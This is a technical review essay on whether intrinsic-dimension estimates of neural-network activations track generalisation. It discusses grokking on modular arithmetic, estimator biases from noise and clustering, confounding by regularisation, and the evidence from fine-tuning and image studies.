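If a network carries out the learned algorithm exactly, TwoNN gives an infinite dimension for its last-layer activations, even though they lie on a one-dimensional curve. All pairs with the same sum have identical activations, so removing duplicates leaves 97 points. Each point has two equally near neighbours, one for a slightly larger sum and one for a slightly smaller sum, which makes the ratio of the two distances 1 and the estimate infinite. A finite last-layer estimate in a grokked network must therefore come from departures from the exact algorithm, such as remnants of the memorised table.

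*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) generalised the algorithm to other operations, including the composition of permutations. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that networks solve modular multiplication with only a few frequencies by first turning it into addition. Modulo 7, for instance, 2 = 3² and 4 = 3⁴, so multiplying 2 by 4 amounts to adding the exponents, which gives 3⁶ = 1. Multiplication had seemed to require nearly all frequencies because earlier analyses looked for waves in the numbers instead of in their exponents. The participation ratio avoids this problem because it does not depend on the choice of waves.

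### Removing the memorised table

Nanda and colleagues divide training into memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup. The network first memorises the training pairs, then gradually builds the Fourier algorithm, and finally loses the memorising components. *A Toy Model of Universality* places grokking in the cleanup phase. The algorithm already exists by then, but the memorising components add noise to its scores on new pairs until they shrink enough.

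Cleanup would raise test accuracy and lower the dimension together. A defender of the causal view could reply that cleanup is itself a fall in dimension, since the memorising components occupy the extra directions. As with the MLP that compressed without generalising, the two sides would then disagree about whether the number of directions matters or only which ones the network keeps.

In *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, Mehendale and Chopra (2026) measured how many directions such a network uses. They trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 97 and removed the weakest singular directions from one weight matrix at a time until the outputs changed by more than 10%. Before the networks generalised, each matrix needed at least 27 to 53 directions. Afterwards, 8 to 13 were enough, about as many as four to six frequencies would require.

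Weight decay alone did not cause the fall. The effective rank of the matrix that feeds the transformer's fully connected block fell by about 60% in networks that grokked, but by only 15 to 23% in networks that fitted their training data without generalising. Most of the unsuccessful networks had weaker weight decay, but one had as much as the successful ones. These are measurements of weights rather than activations, but they suggest that the learned algorithm accounts for much of the compression.

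Mehendale and Chopra also limited the rank of a matrix throughout training. If having fewer directions caused grokking, this limit should have sped it up. Limiting the matrix that feeds the fully connected block to rank 32, 24 or 16 never reduced the average time to 95% test accuracy, although the solution needed at most 13 directions. Limiting the embedding matrix stopped 15 of 20 runs from grokking. They limited rank by writing the matrix as a product of two smaller ones. This itself changes the speed of learning, so they compared each limited network with one that had a similar product but no limit on rank. Comparison with an ordinary network misleadingly made low rank appear to speed up grokking.

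This is good evidence that low rank in the weights does not by itself make generalisation happen earlier. It does not fully settle the dispute over Kazanskii's penalty, because that penalty acts on activations and starts only after the network has had time to memorise. A hard cap on rank from the first step may also prevent training from finding the algorithm in ways it otherwise would.

### Circuit efficiency

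*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) offers a reason why training would replace a table that already fits the data. It treats the table and the algorithm as two circuits, or internal mechanisms that turn inputs into scores. A circuit is efficient if it produces large scores from small weights. Larger scores reduce the usual classification loss even when every training answer is already right, while weight decay penalises larger weights. Training can therefore keep lowering the sum of the loss and the penalty by relying less on an inefficient circuit and more on an efficient one. Grokking follows if the algorithm is more efficient than the table but slower to learn.

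Every new training pair adds to the table, so the table becomes less efficient as the training set grows, while the algorithm's efficiency stays the same. At some critical size the two should be equally efficient. Varma and colleagues inferred that a network that had already grokked would return to memorisation if training continued on a small enough subset, and they confirmed this with addition modulo 113. Test accuracy dropped sharply to nearly zero below a certain subset size, and as they had predicted, that size was the same for different strengths of weight decay. Of 200 networks they ran near the critical size, at least six generalised late but only partially, and one of these reached a test accuracy of 83%.

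This explanation does not involve dimension. Efficiency depends on the size of the weights, and the efficient circuit happens to use few directions. Networks that return to memorisation would be a useful test, because a memorised lookup table replaces the learned algorithm while weight decay stays constant. If the algorithm determines the dimension, the dimension should rise again.

More recent papers link the length of the delay before grokking to the size of the weights. In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026), networks trained with the same weight decay and a tenfold range of learning rates all grokked when their weight norm had shrunk to about 49, although the time this took varied sevenfold. In *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026), raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1 brought the average grokking step forward from 12,700 to 2,100, but none of the ten runs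 grokked at 0.01 or at 5. Within the range where networks grok, stronger weight decay therefore makes grokking earlier. If it also lowers rank, earlier grokking and lower dimension will be correlated across runs, even if neither affects the other.

### Lazy and rich training

Varma and colleagues say the biggest limitation of their explanation is that it relies on weight decay, since networks can grok without weight decay. They suspect that gradient descent itself also tends to produce efficient circuits, as weight decay does.

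Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, attribute grokking instead to a late change from lazy to rich training. In lazy training, a network fits its data through many tiny changes to its weights and keeps nearly the same internal features it had at random initialisation. In rich training, the features change. In their account, a network groks if it first fits the training data lazily and only later learns features that generalise. Kumar and colleagues produced grokking in two-layer networks with plain gradient descent and no weight decay, while the total size of the weights increased. Multiplying the network's output by a larger constant made training lazier and lengthened the delay before generalisation, and a small enough constant removed the delay.

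Rich training can lower the effective dimension without weight decay. In one task, the output depends on a single direction in the input, and the network's weights align with that direction as it learns features. Suppose the signals reaching the hidden units start with variance 1 in each of 100 directions, and the variance in the useful direction grows to 51 while the rest stay the same. The participation ratio then falls from 100 to 8.3, although the variance has not fallen in any direction and the weights have grown. The TwoNN estimate would hardly change, because the signals still vary as much as before in the other 99 directions.

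Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) found in *Two Speeds of Learning* that the change is more gradual than a switch from lazy to rich training. On modular addition, permutations and a third task, the last-layer activations improved gradually well before the networks grokked, while the output weights stayed fitted to the training examples. They measured the activations by their "critical dimension", the number of random directions needed for a linear rule to separate the answers at least half the time after projecting the activations onto them. This measures how easily the answers can be told apart, so it can fall even if the dimension of the activations themselves stays the same.

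### Does the dimension fall without weight decay?

Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, argue that weight decay often matters because computers round numbers. After a network has fitted its training data, it can keep reducing the loss by scaling up all its scores. The loss depends on a sum of exponentials of the scores. Once the right answer's score exceeds another by about 17, the other score's term is too small to change the sum in 32-bit arithmetic. When this happens to all the other terms, the computed loss is exactly zero and so is the gradient for the right answer, so learning can stop before the network generalises.

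Prieto and colleagues replaced the exponentials in the softmax with a function that grows more slowly. Networks that had previously only memorised their training data then grokked without regularisation, even though their weights grew substantially. They also removed the part of each gradient that merely rescales the weights. With this change, a transformer reached 100% test accuracy on subtraction modulo 113 within 400 steps, without first memorising the training data. Weight decay may therefore help generalisation by limiting the size of the output scores, and its lowering of the rank may be a separate effect.

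Prieto and colleagues tracked the size of the weights, not the dimension of the activations. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) also reports grokking without weight decay while the weights grew steadily. No published study seems to have measured the last-layer dimension, by TwoNN or the participation ratio, in networks that grok without weight decay. The closest evidence, on the rank of weight matrices, is mixed.

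Mehendale and Chopra trained a two-layer MLP on addition modulo 97 with squared error. It grokked at about step 12,700 without weight decay and at nearly the same step with a weight decay coefficient of 0.01. The effective rank of its first weight matrix fell by 14.9% without weight decay, 9.7% with a coefficient of 0.01 and 0.5% with a coefficient of 0.1. So weight decay reduced the fall in rank, because it restrained the growth of the strongest directions. Nearly all of the fall came after the network had generalised.

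Later changes in the effective rank depended on a detail of the optimiser. Mehendale and Chopra continued training from step 20,000, when test accuracy was already perfect, and varied a small constant that AdamW adds to prevent division by zero. Depending on its value, the effective rank rose from about 115 to 118 or fell as low as 95. Even in the standard runs, the MLP needed at least 122 of its 128 directions to keep its outputs within 10%, so it had generalised without much compression.

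Rank can fall without weight decay and while the weights grow, but it does not always do so. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) found no low-rank solution without weight decay in its main grokking experiment. When the training set contained 90% of the data, however, effective rank still fell as the network generalised without weight decay. In some of Truong's MLPs, the effective rank of the embeddings fell for a second time long after grokking, while the total size of the weights roughly doubled.

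Models with fixed features learn only their output weights, so the activations that feed those weights never change and their dimension cannot fall. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) lists several results on delayed generalisation in such models, including a proof for a form of linear regression trained with weight decay.

Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, analyse a simple model in which each input contains one weak feature that always reveals the label and many random features that are useless on new data. The model quickly fits its training examples with the random features and only slowly learns to use the reliable one. It groks without weight decay, and too much weight decay prevents it from reaching the target accuracy.

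One of their experiments has 360 random features with variance 1 and a reliable feature that takes the values ±0.01. The model multiplies the reliable feature by two weights in turn. After training without weight decay, each weight is close to 10, so the signal between them is about ±0.1, with a variance of 0.01. The participation ratio of the reliable signal and the random features together is about 360 both before and after grokking. The model generalises because its output weights for the random features shrink towards zero, while the features themselves remain.

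## Whether the estimates measure dimension

The evidence that regularisation and grokking lower the dimension of activations consists of estimates. In the early layers of most networks, these estimates rise from one layer to the next. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, prove that the true dimension cannot rise in this way. They conclude that the common estimates cannot be used to measure the dimension of activations, or even to compare it between layers. If they are right, last-layer estimates might still predict accuracy, but for reasons that have little to do with dimension.

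### Why a layer cannot add dimensions

A function is Lipschitz if it stretches distances by at most a fixed factor. Matrix multiplication, convolution, pooling, and the usual nonlinear functions and normalisation steps are all Lipschitz, and so is any chain of them. Standard attention is not Lipschitz when its inputs can be arbitrarily large, but it is on any bounded set of inputs, so the theorem holds there.

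The proof uses the pointwise dimension, which is also what TwoNN aims to estimate. Let μ(x, r) be the share of the data within a distance r of the point x. The dimension at x is the limit, as r shrinks to zero, of

log μ(x, r) / log r

Halving r halves the share on a curve and quarters it on a sheet, which gives dimensions of 1 and 2.

Suppose a layer f stretches distances by at most a factor of L. Every point within r of x then lands within Lr of f(x), so the ball of radius Lr around f(x) contains at least as much of the data as the ball of radius r around x. If the share of the data around x shrinks like r^d, the share around f(x) cannot shrink any faster. The dimension at f(x) is therefore at most d, because L only adds a constant to log r, whose magnitude grows without limit as r approaches zero. The same argument applies to every later layer, and separately to each piece of a cloud made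 of several disconnected surfaces, such as one for each class.

Schulte and Rügamer add a stricter result for networks that take text. A finite vocabulary allows only countably many inputs, and a countable set of points has dimension zero. Modular arithmetic is an extreme case. For division modulo 97, the activations in each layer are at most 9,312 separate points, so their true dimension is zero both before and after grokking. A fall in the estimate during grokking can therefore only reflect a change in how these points are arranged. For images, Schulte and Rügamer consider a continuous surface a fair idealisation because light varies continuously, even though a camera records it in steps.

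### What makes the estimates rise

Schulte and Rügamer tested TwoNN and a maximum likelihood estimator with 20 neighbours on sets of 5,000 points spread evenly through balls of known dimension. Both estimates were too low, and the shortfall grew steeply with the true dimension. Adding unused coordinates made little difference. A higher true dimension still gives a higher estimate, so this shortfall cannot produce a false rise from one layer to the next unless something else also changes between them.

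They looked for it in image classifiers and in three language models, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B. For the language models, they used the vector at the last token of each of 10,000 passages. The estimates rose in the early layers of all three. In the image classifier ResNet-34, the estimates rose even for photographs of a single category, so a mixture of categories did not cause the rise.

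In the language models, the distances to near and far neighbours grew by similar amounts. Multiplying all distances by a constant would not change their ratios, but adding a constant moves the ratios towards one, which raises the estimate. If a typical point's two nearest neighbours are at distances 10 and 11, the estimate from their ratio is log 2 / log 1.1, or 7.3. Adding 10 to both distances gives 20 and 21, and the estimate becomes 14.2.

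The layers were all 4,096 wide, so their width could not explain the growth. The angles between vectors could not explain it either, because the average cosine similarity hardly changed with depth. The vectors got longer as the distances grew, but in the convolutional networks they tended to get shorter with depth, so expansion is not a general explanation. The entropy of the eigenvalues matched the estimates most closely, rising and falling with them in language models, convolutional networks and vision transformers. Schulte and Rügamer suggest that the estimates reflect how evenly the variance is spread over straight directions.

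For Gaussian clouds, Hadfield derives a rough approximation in which the TwoNN estimate equals a participation ratio computed from the standard deviations along the cloud's axes. The approximation matches typical distances between points, but TwoNN uses the smallest ones, so the approximation should fail when neighbours are very close together. For 1,000 points in a plane, it gave 1.51 and TwoNN gave 1.94. The approximation is more plausible in high dimensions, where even the nearest neighbours are far apart.

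The two measures are not interchangeable, though, even when their curves across layers are similar. Among the self-supervised networks that Mordacq and colleagues studied, the more accurate ones had a lower intrinsic dimension, yet choosing the network with the highest effective rank also picked out a good one. That would be hard to explain if TwoNN and related estimators measured only the spread of variance.

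A rising estimate also need not be a mistake. The theorem concerns ever smaller balls, while TwoNN works at the distance between neighbours. TwoNN gives an estimate of about 1 for a thin enough strip, so a layer that widens the strip into a square raises the estimate to about 2, although the true dimension was 2 all along. The estimate rises because more directions have enough spread to affect the distances between neighbours, and the number of such directions may be worth knowing. So "no guide" is fair if the estimates are read as the dimension of an underlying surface, but too strong if they are read as dimension at a stated scale.

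### When a trend is enough

In 2022, Brown and colleagues attributed such rises to errors in the estimates. They needed only "trends and ID comparisons" to be consistent, and they considered the estimate a valid measure of complexity regardless of such errors.

The theorem does not contradict their main result. It concerns the layers of one network, while they compared the last layer of many networks, where stronger weight decay could still lower the dimension. Their ratio of peak to last-layer dimension is harder to defend, because it compares layers of the same network. The true dimension is never higher in a later layer than at the input, yet the peaks that Konz and Mazurowski measured were about twice the estimated dimension of the raw images.

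For the last layer, the question is what happens to the bias:

change in estimate = change in dimension + change in bias

A constant bias cancels when two estimates are compared. A bias that depends only on the true dimension may distort the size of a change, but it keeps networks in the right order as long as the estimate still increases with the dimension. TwoNN has this second kind of bias on clean data. *A Universal Nearest-Neighbor Estimator for Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Ong, Bobrowski and colleagues, 2026) lists TwoNN estimates of 5.85 for a six-dimensional sphere and 9.40 for a ten-dimensional one, from 2,500 points each. The shortfall grows with the dimension, so a real fall in dimension would look smaller than it is.

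Noise can raise the estimate well above the true dimension. When the six-dimensional sphere lay in an eleven-dimensional space with noise in every direction, the TwoNN estimate was 8.58 at the lower noise level and 10.23 at the higher one. Removing the noise would therefore lower the estimate from 10.2 to 5.9, although the sphere has six dimensions throughout. Ong and colleagues give the lower noise level as 0.01, which as a standard deviation would be only about 3% of the distance between neighbours. That seems too little to have such an effect, so the figure is probably a variance, which would make the standard deviation about a quarter of the distance.

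With dropout switched off, activations contain no random noise, but they can contain small irregular variation, such as the remnants of memorised examples, that affects neighbours in the same way. Regularisation is likely to reduce this variation. Weight decay could therefore lower the estimate by 40% through this effect alone, without changing the main surface. Dropout also lowers the estimate, but this is only limited evidence that the dimension itself falls, because both methods tend to suppress weak directions and could change the estimator's bias in the same way.

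The reply therefore supports using the estimates to predict generalisation, since an estimate that responds to irregular variation could be a good sign of generalisation whatever it measures. But the explanations of why low dimension should help, such as the bound that shrinks like N^(−1/d), require d to be the dimension, so the reply does not rescue them.

### Estimates on data of known dimension

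The most extreme calibration failure is in Adly's *Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate* (2026), a study of how much training data a built-in symmetry saves. Adly planned to measure the dimension of activations, and first tested the estimators on spheres of one to eight dimensions, with 500 points in a 32-dimensional space and noise of 0.05. TwoNN gave 18.7 for a true dimension of one, and its estimates were about 2 to 18 times too high across the range. The participation ratio also failed, because it missed the curved structure. The average error exceeded the 50% limit Adly had set in advance, so Adly draws no conclusions from the study's dimension estimates.

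If the circle had radius one and the noise had that standard deviation in each coordinate, neighbours along the circle would be about 0.013 apart, while noise in 32 coordinates would typically move two points about 0.4 apart. The noise would then almost entirely determine which two points were nearest to a given point, which would explain the size of the error. At that scale the cloud extends in 32 directions, so 18.7 is better understood as an underestimate of 32 than as an overestimate of 1.

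Doimo estimated the dimension of 20,000 points on a noisy spiral in the plane. The estimate was 2 when neighbours were closer together than the noise level and 1 when they were more than ten times as far apart.

| Data | True dimension | TwoNN estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 points in a cube, no noise | 50 | 34 | Doimo |
| 2,500 points on a sphere, no noise | 6 | 5.85 | Ong and colleagues |
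| The same sphere, stronger noise in 11 dimensions | 6 | 10.23 | Ong and colleagues |
| 20,000 points on a spiral, neighbours closer than the noise | 1 | 2 | Doimo |
| 500 points on a circle, noise in 32 dimensions | 1 | 18.7 | Adly |

More data brings neighbours closer together, which reduces the shortfall on clean data but increases the effect of noise. Even without noise, the improvement is slow. Over 24 standard test shapes, the average error of TwoNN was 13.5% with 625 points and 10.2% with 5,000. *Derivation of the Sample-Size Scaling of TWO-NN Intrinsic-Dimension Estimates from Molecular Dynamics* (2026) explains that, on a smooth surface, the errors from curvature and uneven density scale with even powers of the distance between neighbours. With N points in d dimensions, that distance is proportional to N^(−1/d), so the largest error is proportional to N^(−2/d). Halving it takes 2^(d/2)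 times as many points, which is twice as many in two dimensions, 16 times as many in eight and 256 times as many in sixteen.

Using closer neighbours reduces the error from curvature but makes the estimate more sensitive to noise. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux credit TwoNN with avoiding curvature as far as possible, because two neighbours span the smallest patch that can yield an estimate. Farther neighbours may lie on a different part of the surface. Ong and colleagues suspect this happened on a one-dimensional helix, where the eighth neighbour could be on the next turn.

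Differences in vector length can also affect the estimates. *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* (Huang, Chen and Chung, 2026) tested a 70-dimensional Gaussian cloud whose points had widely varying lengths. DANCo, an estimator that uses the angles between neighbours as well as their distances, gave 22.8. Dividing out the known lengths raised the estimate to 71.9. The test did not include TwoNN, but the geometry affects any method based on neighbours, because in high dimensions the points nearest to a long vector tend to be short ones near the centre. Huang and colleagues also applied two versions of their own method to four image classifiers. The two estimates of the peak dimension differed by 100 to 214, so any conclusion that depends on its value is fragile.

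Near-duplicates can lower the estimate. In a ten-dimensional cloud, the average logarithm of the distance ratio is 0.1. Suppose 5% of the points have a near-copy a thousand times closer than their next neighbour. The logarithms of their ratios are about 6.9, which raises the overall average to 0.44 and lowers the maximum likelihood estimate from 10 to 2.3. The straight-line fit avoids most of this error because it leaves out the largest 10% of ratios, but only while the copies make up less than a tenth of the points. If the copies come in larger groups, both nearest neighbours are copies, and the ratios reflect the shape of the group.

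### What the estimate means in a grokked network

A network that has learned modular division should produce large groups of nearly identical activations. If it computed only the answer, the 96 table entries that share an answer would coincide in the last layer, and small departures from this would spread them into a cluster. With 15% of the table in the training set, about 82 validation entries share each answer.

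If the clusters are tight compared with the gaps between them, TwoNN measures only the scatter within each answer's cluster and misses the curve that joins the answers, which is the part of the activations that reflects the algorithm. The average minimum of about 8.5 in Brown and colleagues' grokked transformers would then be the dimension of whatever variation the network had not removed within an answer. In the networks that did not grok, where the average was about 16, neighbouring points need not share an answer, so the two averages would measure different things.

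This is an inference from the geometry, and no published study seems to have tested it. It could be wrong if the vectors for a single answer are spread as widely as the gaps between answers. It would also fail if the measured vectors contain information about the two inputs that the output layer does not use, as they can in transformers, because the vectors for each answer would then form a broad region instead of a tight cluster.

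Gride, which uses farther neighbours than TwoNN, can test whether the points for each answer form a tight cluster. If each answer has about 82 points, Gride would still measure the scatter within a cluster when it uses the 20th and 40th neighbours. The 64th neighbour would usually be in the same cluster but the 128th could not be, so if the clusters are tight, the ratio of their distances would jump and the estimated dimension would fall sharply. If there is no such jump, the clusters are not tight. To measure how the answers are arranged, one could average the vectors for each answer and compute the participation ratio of the 97 averages.

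### Checks on a fall in the estimate

An experimenter can apply the same test of scale to any network by repeating the estimate with the first and second neighbours, the second and fourth, and so on. If a regularised network has a lower estimate than an unregularised one only for the closest neighbours, the likely cause is less small-scale variation. If the gap persists at larger distances, noise is a less likely explanation. A single scale may not be representative, since Doimo found that the estimates for a ResNet-152, with 90,000 images, decreased as the neighbourhoods grew, especially in the layers with high estimates.

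A linear measure of the same activations, such as the participation ratio, helps to identify the kind of change when comparisons use the same number of points and preferably the same inputs. If the TwoNN estimate falls but the participation ratio does not, clusters or near-duplicates may be the cause and are worth ruling out.

Standard errors do not reveal these problems. Using distant neighbours, Doimo estimated the dimension of a two-dimensional surface as 1.930 ± 0.001. Plotting the observed distance ratios against the distribution the formula predicts can at least show a bad fit. Schulte and Rügamer propose another minimum requirement, that estimates should not rise from one layer to the next, but they note that an estimator could meet it and still be wrong.

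Synthetic data can show how large the bias is. Huang and colleagues simulate point clouds of each candidate dimension, with as many points as the real data, and choose the dimension whose statistics match best. This corrects for sample size but not for noise. When the noise was 40% of the distance between neighbours, their average error was still 17.6%, compared with 27.7% for the version that relies on the nearest neighbour. Simulated clouds for a study of regularisation would also need irregular variation and differences in length like those in the network's activations.

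The Lipschitz theorem makes a more direct test possible. An experimenter could train networks on computer-generated images that vary in only five ways, such as an object's horizontal position, vertical position, size, angle and brightness. The last layer's activations would have at most five dimensions whatever the weight decay, so any amount by which an estimate exceeded five would be error. If that amount shrank as weight decay increased, the bias would depend on regularisation, and part of the fall that Brown and colleagues found on photographs could come from the same bias.

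## Whether the correlation holds when regularisation is not what varies

If regularisation lowers the last-layer dimension and separately raises accuracy, it is a confounder, and dimension and accuracy will correlate even if dimension gives no information about accuracy beyond what the regularisation gives. To test whether dimension itself predicts generalisation, researchers need to compare networks with the same regularisation that differ in something else, such as their training data or how long they have trained.

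### Correlations with a common cause

In an invented example, someone trains 25 networks that differ mainly in strength of regularisation and finds these correlations:

| Pair of quantities | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Dimension and accuracy | −0.80 |
| Strength and dimension | −0.90 |
| Strength and accuracy | 0.85 |

The first correlation looks like good evidence for the dimension. But if strength were the only link between the two, they would still have a correlation of −0.90 × 0.85, or −0.765. The partial correlation is the correlation that remains after subtracting from both quantities whatever a straight-line relation with strength predicts. With D for dimension, A for accuracy and S for strength, it is

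r(D, A given S) = [r(D, A) − r(S, D) · r(S, A)] / √[(1 − r(S, D)²)(1 − r(S, A)²)]

In the example, the partial correlation is −0.035 divided by 0.230, or about −0.15. Dimension alone accounts for 64% of the variation in accuracy, but for only about 2% of the variation that regularisation strength leaves unexplained. With 25 networks, a partial correlation this small could easily be chance.

The result is sensitive to small changes in the correlations used to calculate it. If the correlation between dimension and accuracy were −0.85 instead of −0.80, the partial correlation would be −0.37. A small partial correlation also doesn't prove that dimension is irrelevant. The experimenter knows the strength of regularisation exactly but has only a noisy estimate of the dimension. Even if the true dimension determined accuracy, strength might predict accuracy better than the estimate does, and the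 estimate would then seem to add little.

### Matching networks on strength

The partial correlation can also be badly misleading in the other direction, because it assumes straight-line relations. In ResNet-18, accuracy rose and then fell as regularisation became stronger. Here is an invented example with the same shape:

| Strength | Dimension | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 90 |
| 2 | 12 | 93 |
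| 3 | 10 | 94 |
| 4 | 9 | 93 |
| 5 | 8 | 90 |

Regularisation strength completely determines the dimension here, so the dimension adds no information once the strength is known. Yet the partial correlation between dimension and accuracy is −0.95.

Accuracy rises and then falls symmetrically as regularisation strength increases, so its linear correlation with strength is zero and the correction leaves it unchanged. The dimension falls steeply at first and then more slowly. Subtracting the best straight line from it leaves a shallow curve that is high at both ends and low in the middle, almost the accuracy curve upside down. The partial correlation reflects the resemblance between these two curves, both of which result from changing the strength.

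It is safer to train several networks at each regularisation strength and compare only those with the same strength. This works whatever the shape of the curves. In the example, every network at strength 3 has a dimension of 10, so dimension cannot correlate with generalisation among them, and the spurious result disappears.

Networks matched on regularisation have to differ in some other way. Changing only the random starting weights may not make them differ enough. Across fifty trainings of VGG-16, accuracy hardly varied and had no correlation with dimension. Varying the learning rate or the width produces larger differences, but either could be a new confounder. A convincing experiment therefore has to vary several settings and check each one separately.

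### Standards for generalisation measures

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. They varied seven settings (batch size, dropout probability, learning rate, depth, weight decay, width and optimiser) and trained each network until its loss reached a fixed value. They then tested how well more than 40 measures ranked the networks by generalisation gap.

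Jiang and colleagues' basic score is Kendall's rank correlation, τ. Each pair of networks counts as +1 if the network with the higher measure also has the larger generalisation gap, and as −1 if it has the smaller one, and τ is the average over all pairs. For a stricter score, they compute τ only within groups of networks that differ in only one of seven settings. They average over the groups for each setting, then over the seven settings.

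A measure that ranked networks perfectly by depth, but ranked those of equal depth at random, would score 0.362 on the basic test but only 0.11 on the stricter one.

If the last-layer dimension reflected only regularisation, it could score well on dropout and weight decay but would do no better than chance on the other five settings, so its average could be at most 2/7, or about 0.29. The separate scores for batch size, learning rate and width would be more informative than the average, because regularisation could not easily explain a good score on those. Nobody seems to have tested the last-layer dimension this way. Jiang and colleagues list families of measures that include weight norms and sharpness, which is how quickly the loss rises when the weights change a little, but not the dimension of activations. The sharpness measures did best overall, while many norms had a correlation with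 generalisation of the wrong sign.

A good average result can also hide failures in particular conditions. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) examined 24 measures derived from the earlier ones, using 1.6 million ranking evaluations across many experimental conditions. Every measure always predicted the wrong direction of change in at least one condition. When the test covered only SVHN, some measures were fairly robust in 90% of the conditions. *Position* (2025) argues that many generalisation measures are still fragile.

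By these standards, the evidence for dimension-based measures is thin. Tan and colleagues found that training settings confounded the correlation between generalisation and the fractal dimension of the optimiser's path. In *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025) report the broadest test so far on the last layer of language models. They gave 28 models multiple-choice questions on topics such as news, science and cause and effect. For each question, they recorded the output of the last fully connected block at the final token, where the model gives its answer.

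Within the Llama family, models with a lower last-layer dimension tended to be more accurate, but the strength of the correlation varied a lot between datasets. Among all models that did better than the baseline, the correlation disappeared. Joshi and colleagues conclude that the last-layer dimension is at best a very weak proxy for accuracy. They list only six Llama models, which differ in size, generation and whether they had extra training for conversation. Any of these differences could affect both dimension and accuracy.

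In another experiment, only the prompt changed and the model's weights stayed the same, so differences in regularisation cannot explain the results. Adding solved examples to the prompt lowered the last-layer dimension. On arithmetic questions, with up to 50 examples, accuracy generally rose as the dimension fell, most clearly in larger models. Exceptions included a model with 2.8 billion parameters, and some smaller models became less accurate after a certain number of examples.

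However, the number of examples could be a confounder here. Examples show the model what form an answer should take, which could both raise accuracy and make its activations more similar across questions. The experiment still shows that dimension and accuracy can change together without any change in training.

### Fine-tuning with fixed regularisation

*Less is More* reports several experiments on fine-tuning, the further training of an existing language model on a narrower task. In one, the researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa on 10,000 examples from MultiWOZ, a collection of dialogues between people, with a weight decay coefficient of 0.01. They compared the local dimension of its last-layer activations before and after fine-tuning.

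On MultiWOZ dialogues that the model had not trained on, the average dimension fell by 1.19 standard deviations. On Reddit comments and Wikipedia it changed by only 0.08 and 0.10 standard deviations. If weight decay had simply weakened the model's minor directions, the dimension should have fallen on all three kinds of text. Since it fell substantially only on MultiWOZ, the results suggest that the fall came from what the model learned about MultiWOZ dialogues.

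The fall was about the same on training and held-out dialogues, so it indicates that the model has adapted to a kind of text. It does not by itself show how much of this is memorisation.

For a second task, the researchers trained BERT, a language model similar to RoBERTa, to sort utterances into seven emotion classes. They kept the training settings fixed and measured the mean local dimension of the last layer after each of eight passes through the data. It started at 9.94, dropped to about 7.25 after the first pass and then rose to about 8. Validation loss also rose strongly after the first pass while training loss kept falling, the usual sign of overfitting.

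Results were more mixed for F1 scores, which combine the share of the model's predictions of an emotion that are right with the share of that emotion's cases it finds. The researchers left out the neutral class and averaged the scores in two ways. The average that gives common emotions more weight fell after the second pass, but the average that counts all emotions equally kept improving until about the third pass and then levelled off. Stopping at the lowest dimension would therefore have produced a model that was worse at recognising rare emotions.

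The rise in dimension from 7.25 to 8 is also smaller than the effect of noise. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every coordinate of RoBERTa's activations changed the estimate by more than one. Slight irregular differences between activations could therefore account for the rise, without any change in the underlying surface.

In the third task, a model had to track what a user wanted during a MultiWOZ dialogue. Its validation loss reached a minimum after 7,500 batches, but stopping there would have been too early because its accuracy was still improving. The mean local dimension kept falling as accuracy improved, and both levelled off after about 25,000 batches.

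The learning rate decreased during training, which would slow any change in dimension or accuracy. This is probably not the whole explanation, because in runs of 50 passes the dimension levelled off after about 20, when the learning rate would still have been at about 60% of its peak if it fell steadily to zero.

The dimension gave useful information in both tasks, but about different aspects of performance. On emotions, it rose along with validation loss, although one average of the F1 scores was still improving. It kept falling as accuracy improved on dialogues, even after validation loss had passed its minimum. Nobody could have known in advance which measure it would follow. Each task also used a single set of training settings, so neither experiment shows that the dimension can rank separately trained models.

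### Different images

In *The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization*, Konz and Mazurowski compared networks trained on different data. As in their study of peak dimension, they trained VGG and ResNet networks on two-class tasks from seven medical image datasets, such as chest X-rays and brain scans, and four natural image datasets. Once each network fitted its 500 to 1,750 training images, they applied TwoNN to the last hidden layer's activations for those images.

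Test loss generally rose with the last-layer dimension for both natural and medical images. Differences in regularisation are unlikely to have caused this, because the experiments varied the data, the architecture and the number of images. The view that low dimension signals generalisation applies only to networks that fit their training data, and all of these did.

However, the difficulty of the images is a likely confounder. Konz and Mazurowski found that the dimension of the images was usually an upper limit on the last-layer dimension, and that test loss also rose with the dimension of the images. Complex images could therefore produce both a high-dimensional last layer and a high loss. In that case, the last-layer dimension would help to predict which datasets are hard, but it might not identify the best of several networks trained on the same dataset.

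Dimension also does not fully explain why loss differs between datasets, since networks trained on medical images had a much higher loss than those trained on natural images of similar dimension. Konz and Mazurowski propose that the cause is label sharpness, which is high when very similar images can have different labels, as when a small tumour changes the label of a scan but hardly changes the image. They estimate it by dividing the difference between two images' labels by the distance between the images and taking the largest value over many pairs. It was typically about 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ for medical images and 1 × 10⁻⁴ for natural ones.

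Their formula based on the dimension d of the images gives a limit on test loss that is proportional to label sharpness times N^(−1/d), where N is the number of training images. With 1,000 images, doubling the dimension from 10 to 20 raises the limit by 41%, while making the labels 2.5 times as sharp raises it by 150%. Ranking two datasets by dimension alone could therefore easily put them in the wrong order.

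### Wrong labels

Experiments with wrong labels separate memorisation from regularisation most clearly. Ansuini and colleagues found a higher dimension in a network that had fitted randomly reassigned labels than in one trained on the true labels. Jiang and colleagues warn against drawing general conclusions from sets of models made this way, because relabelling is an artificial change to the dataset. A measure could distinguish networks trained on true labels from those trained on random ones and still fail to rank networks that were all trained on true labels.

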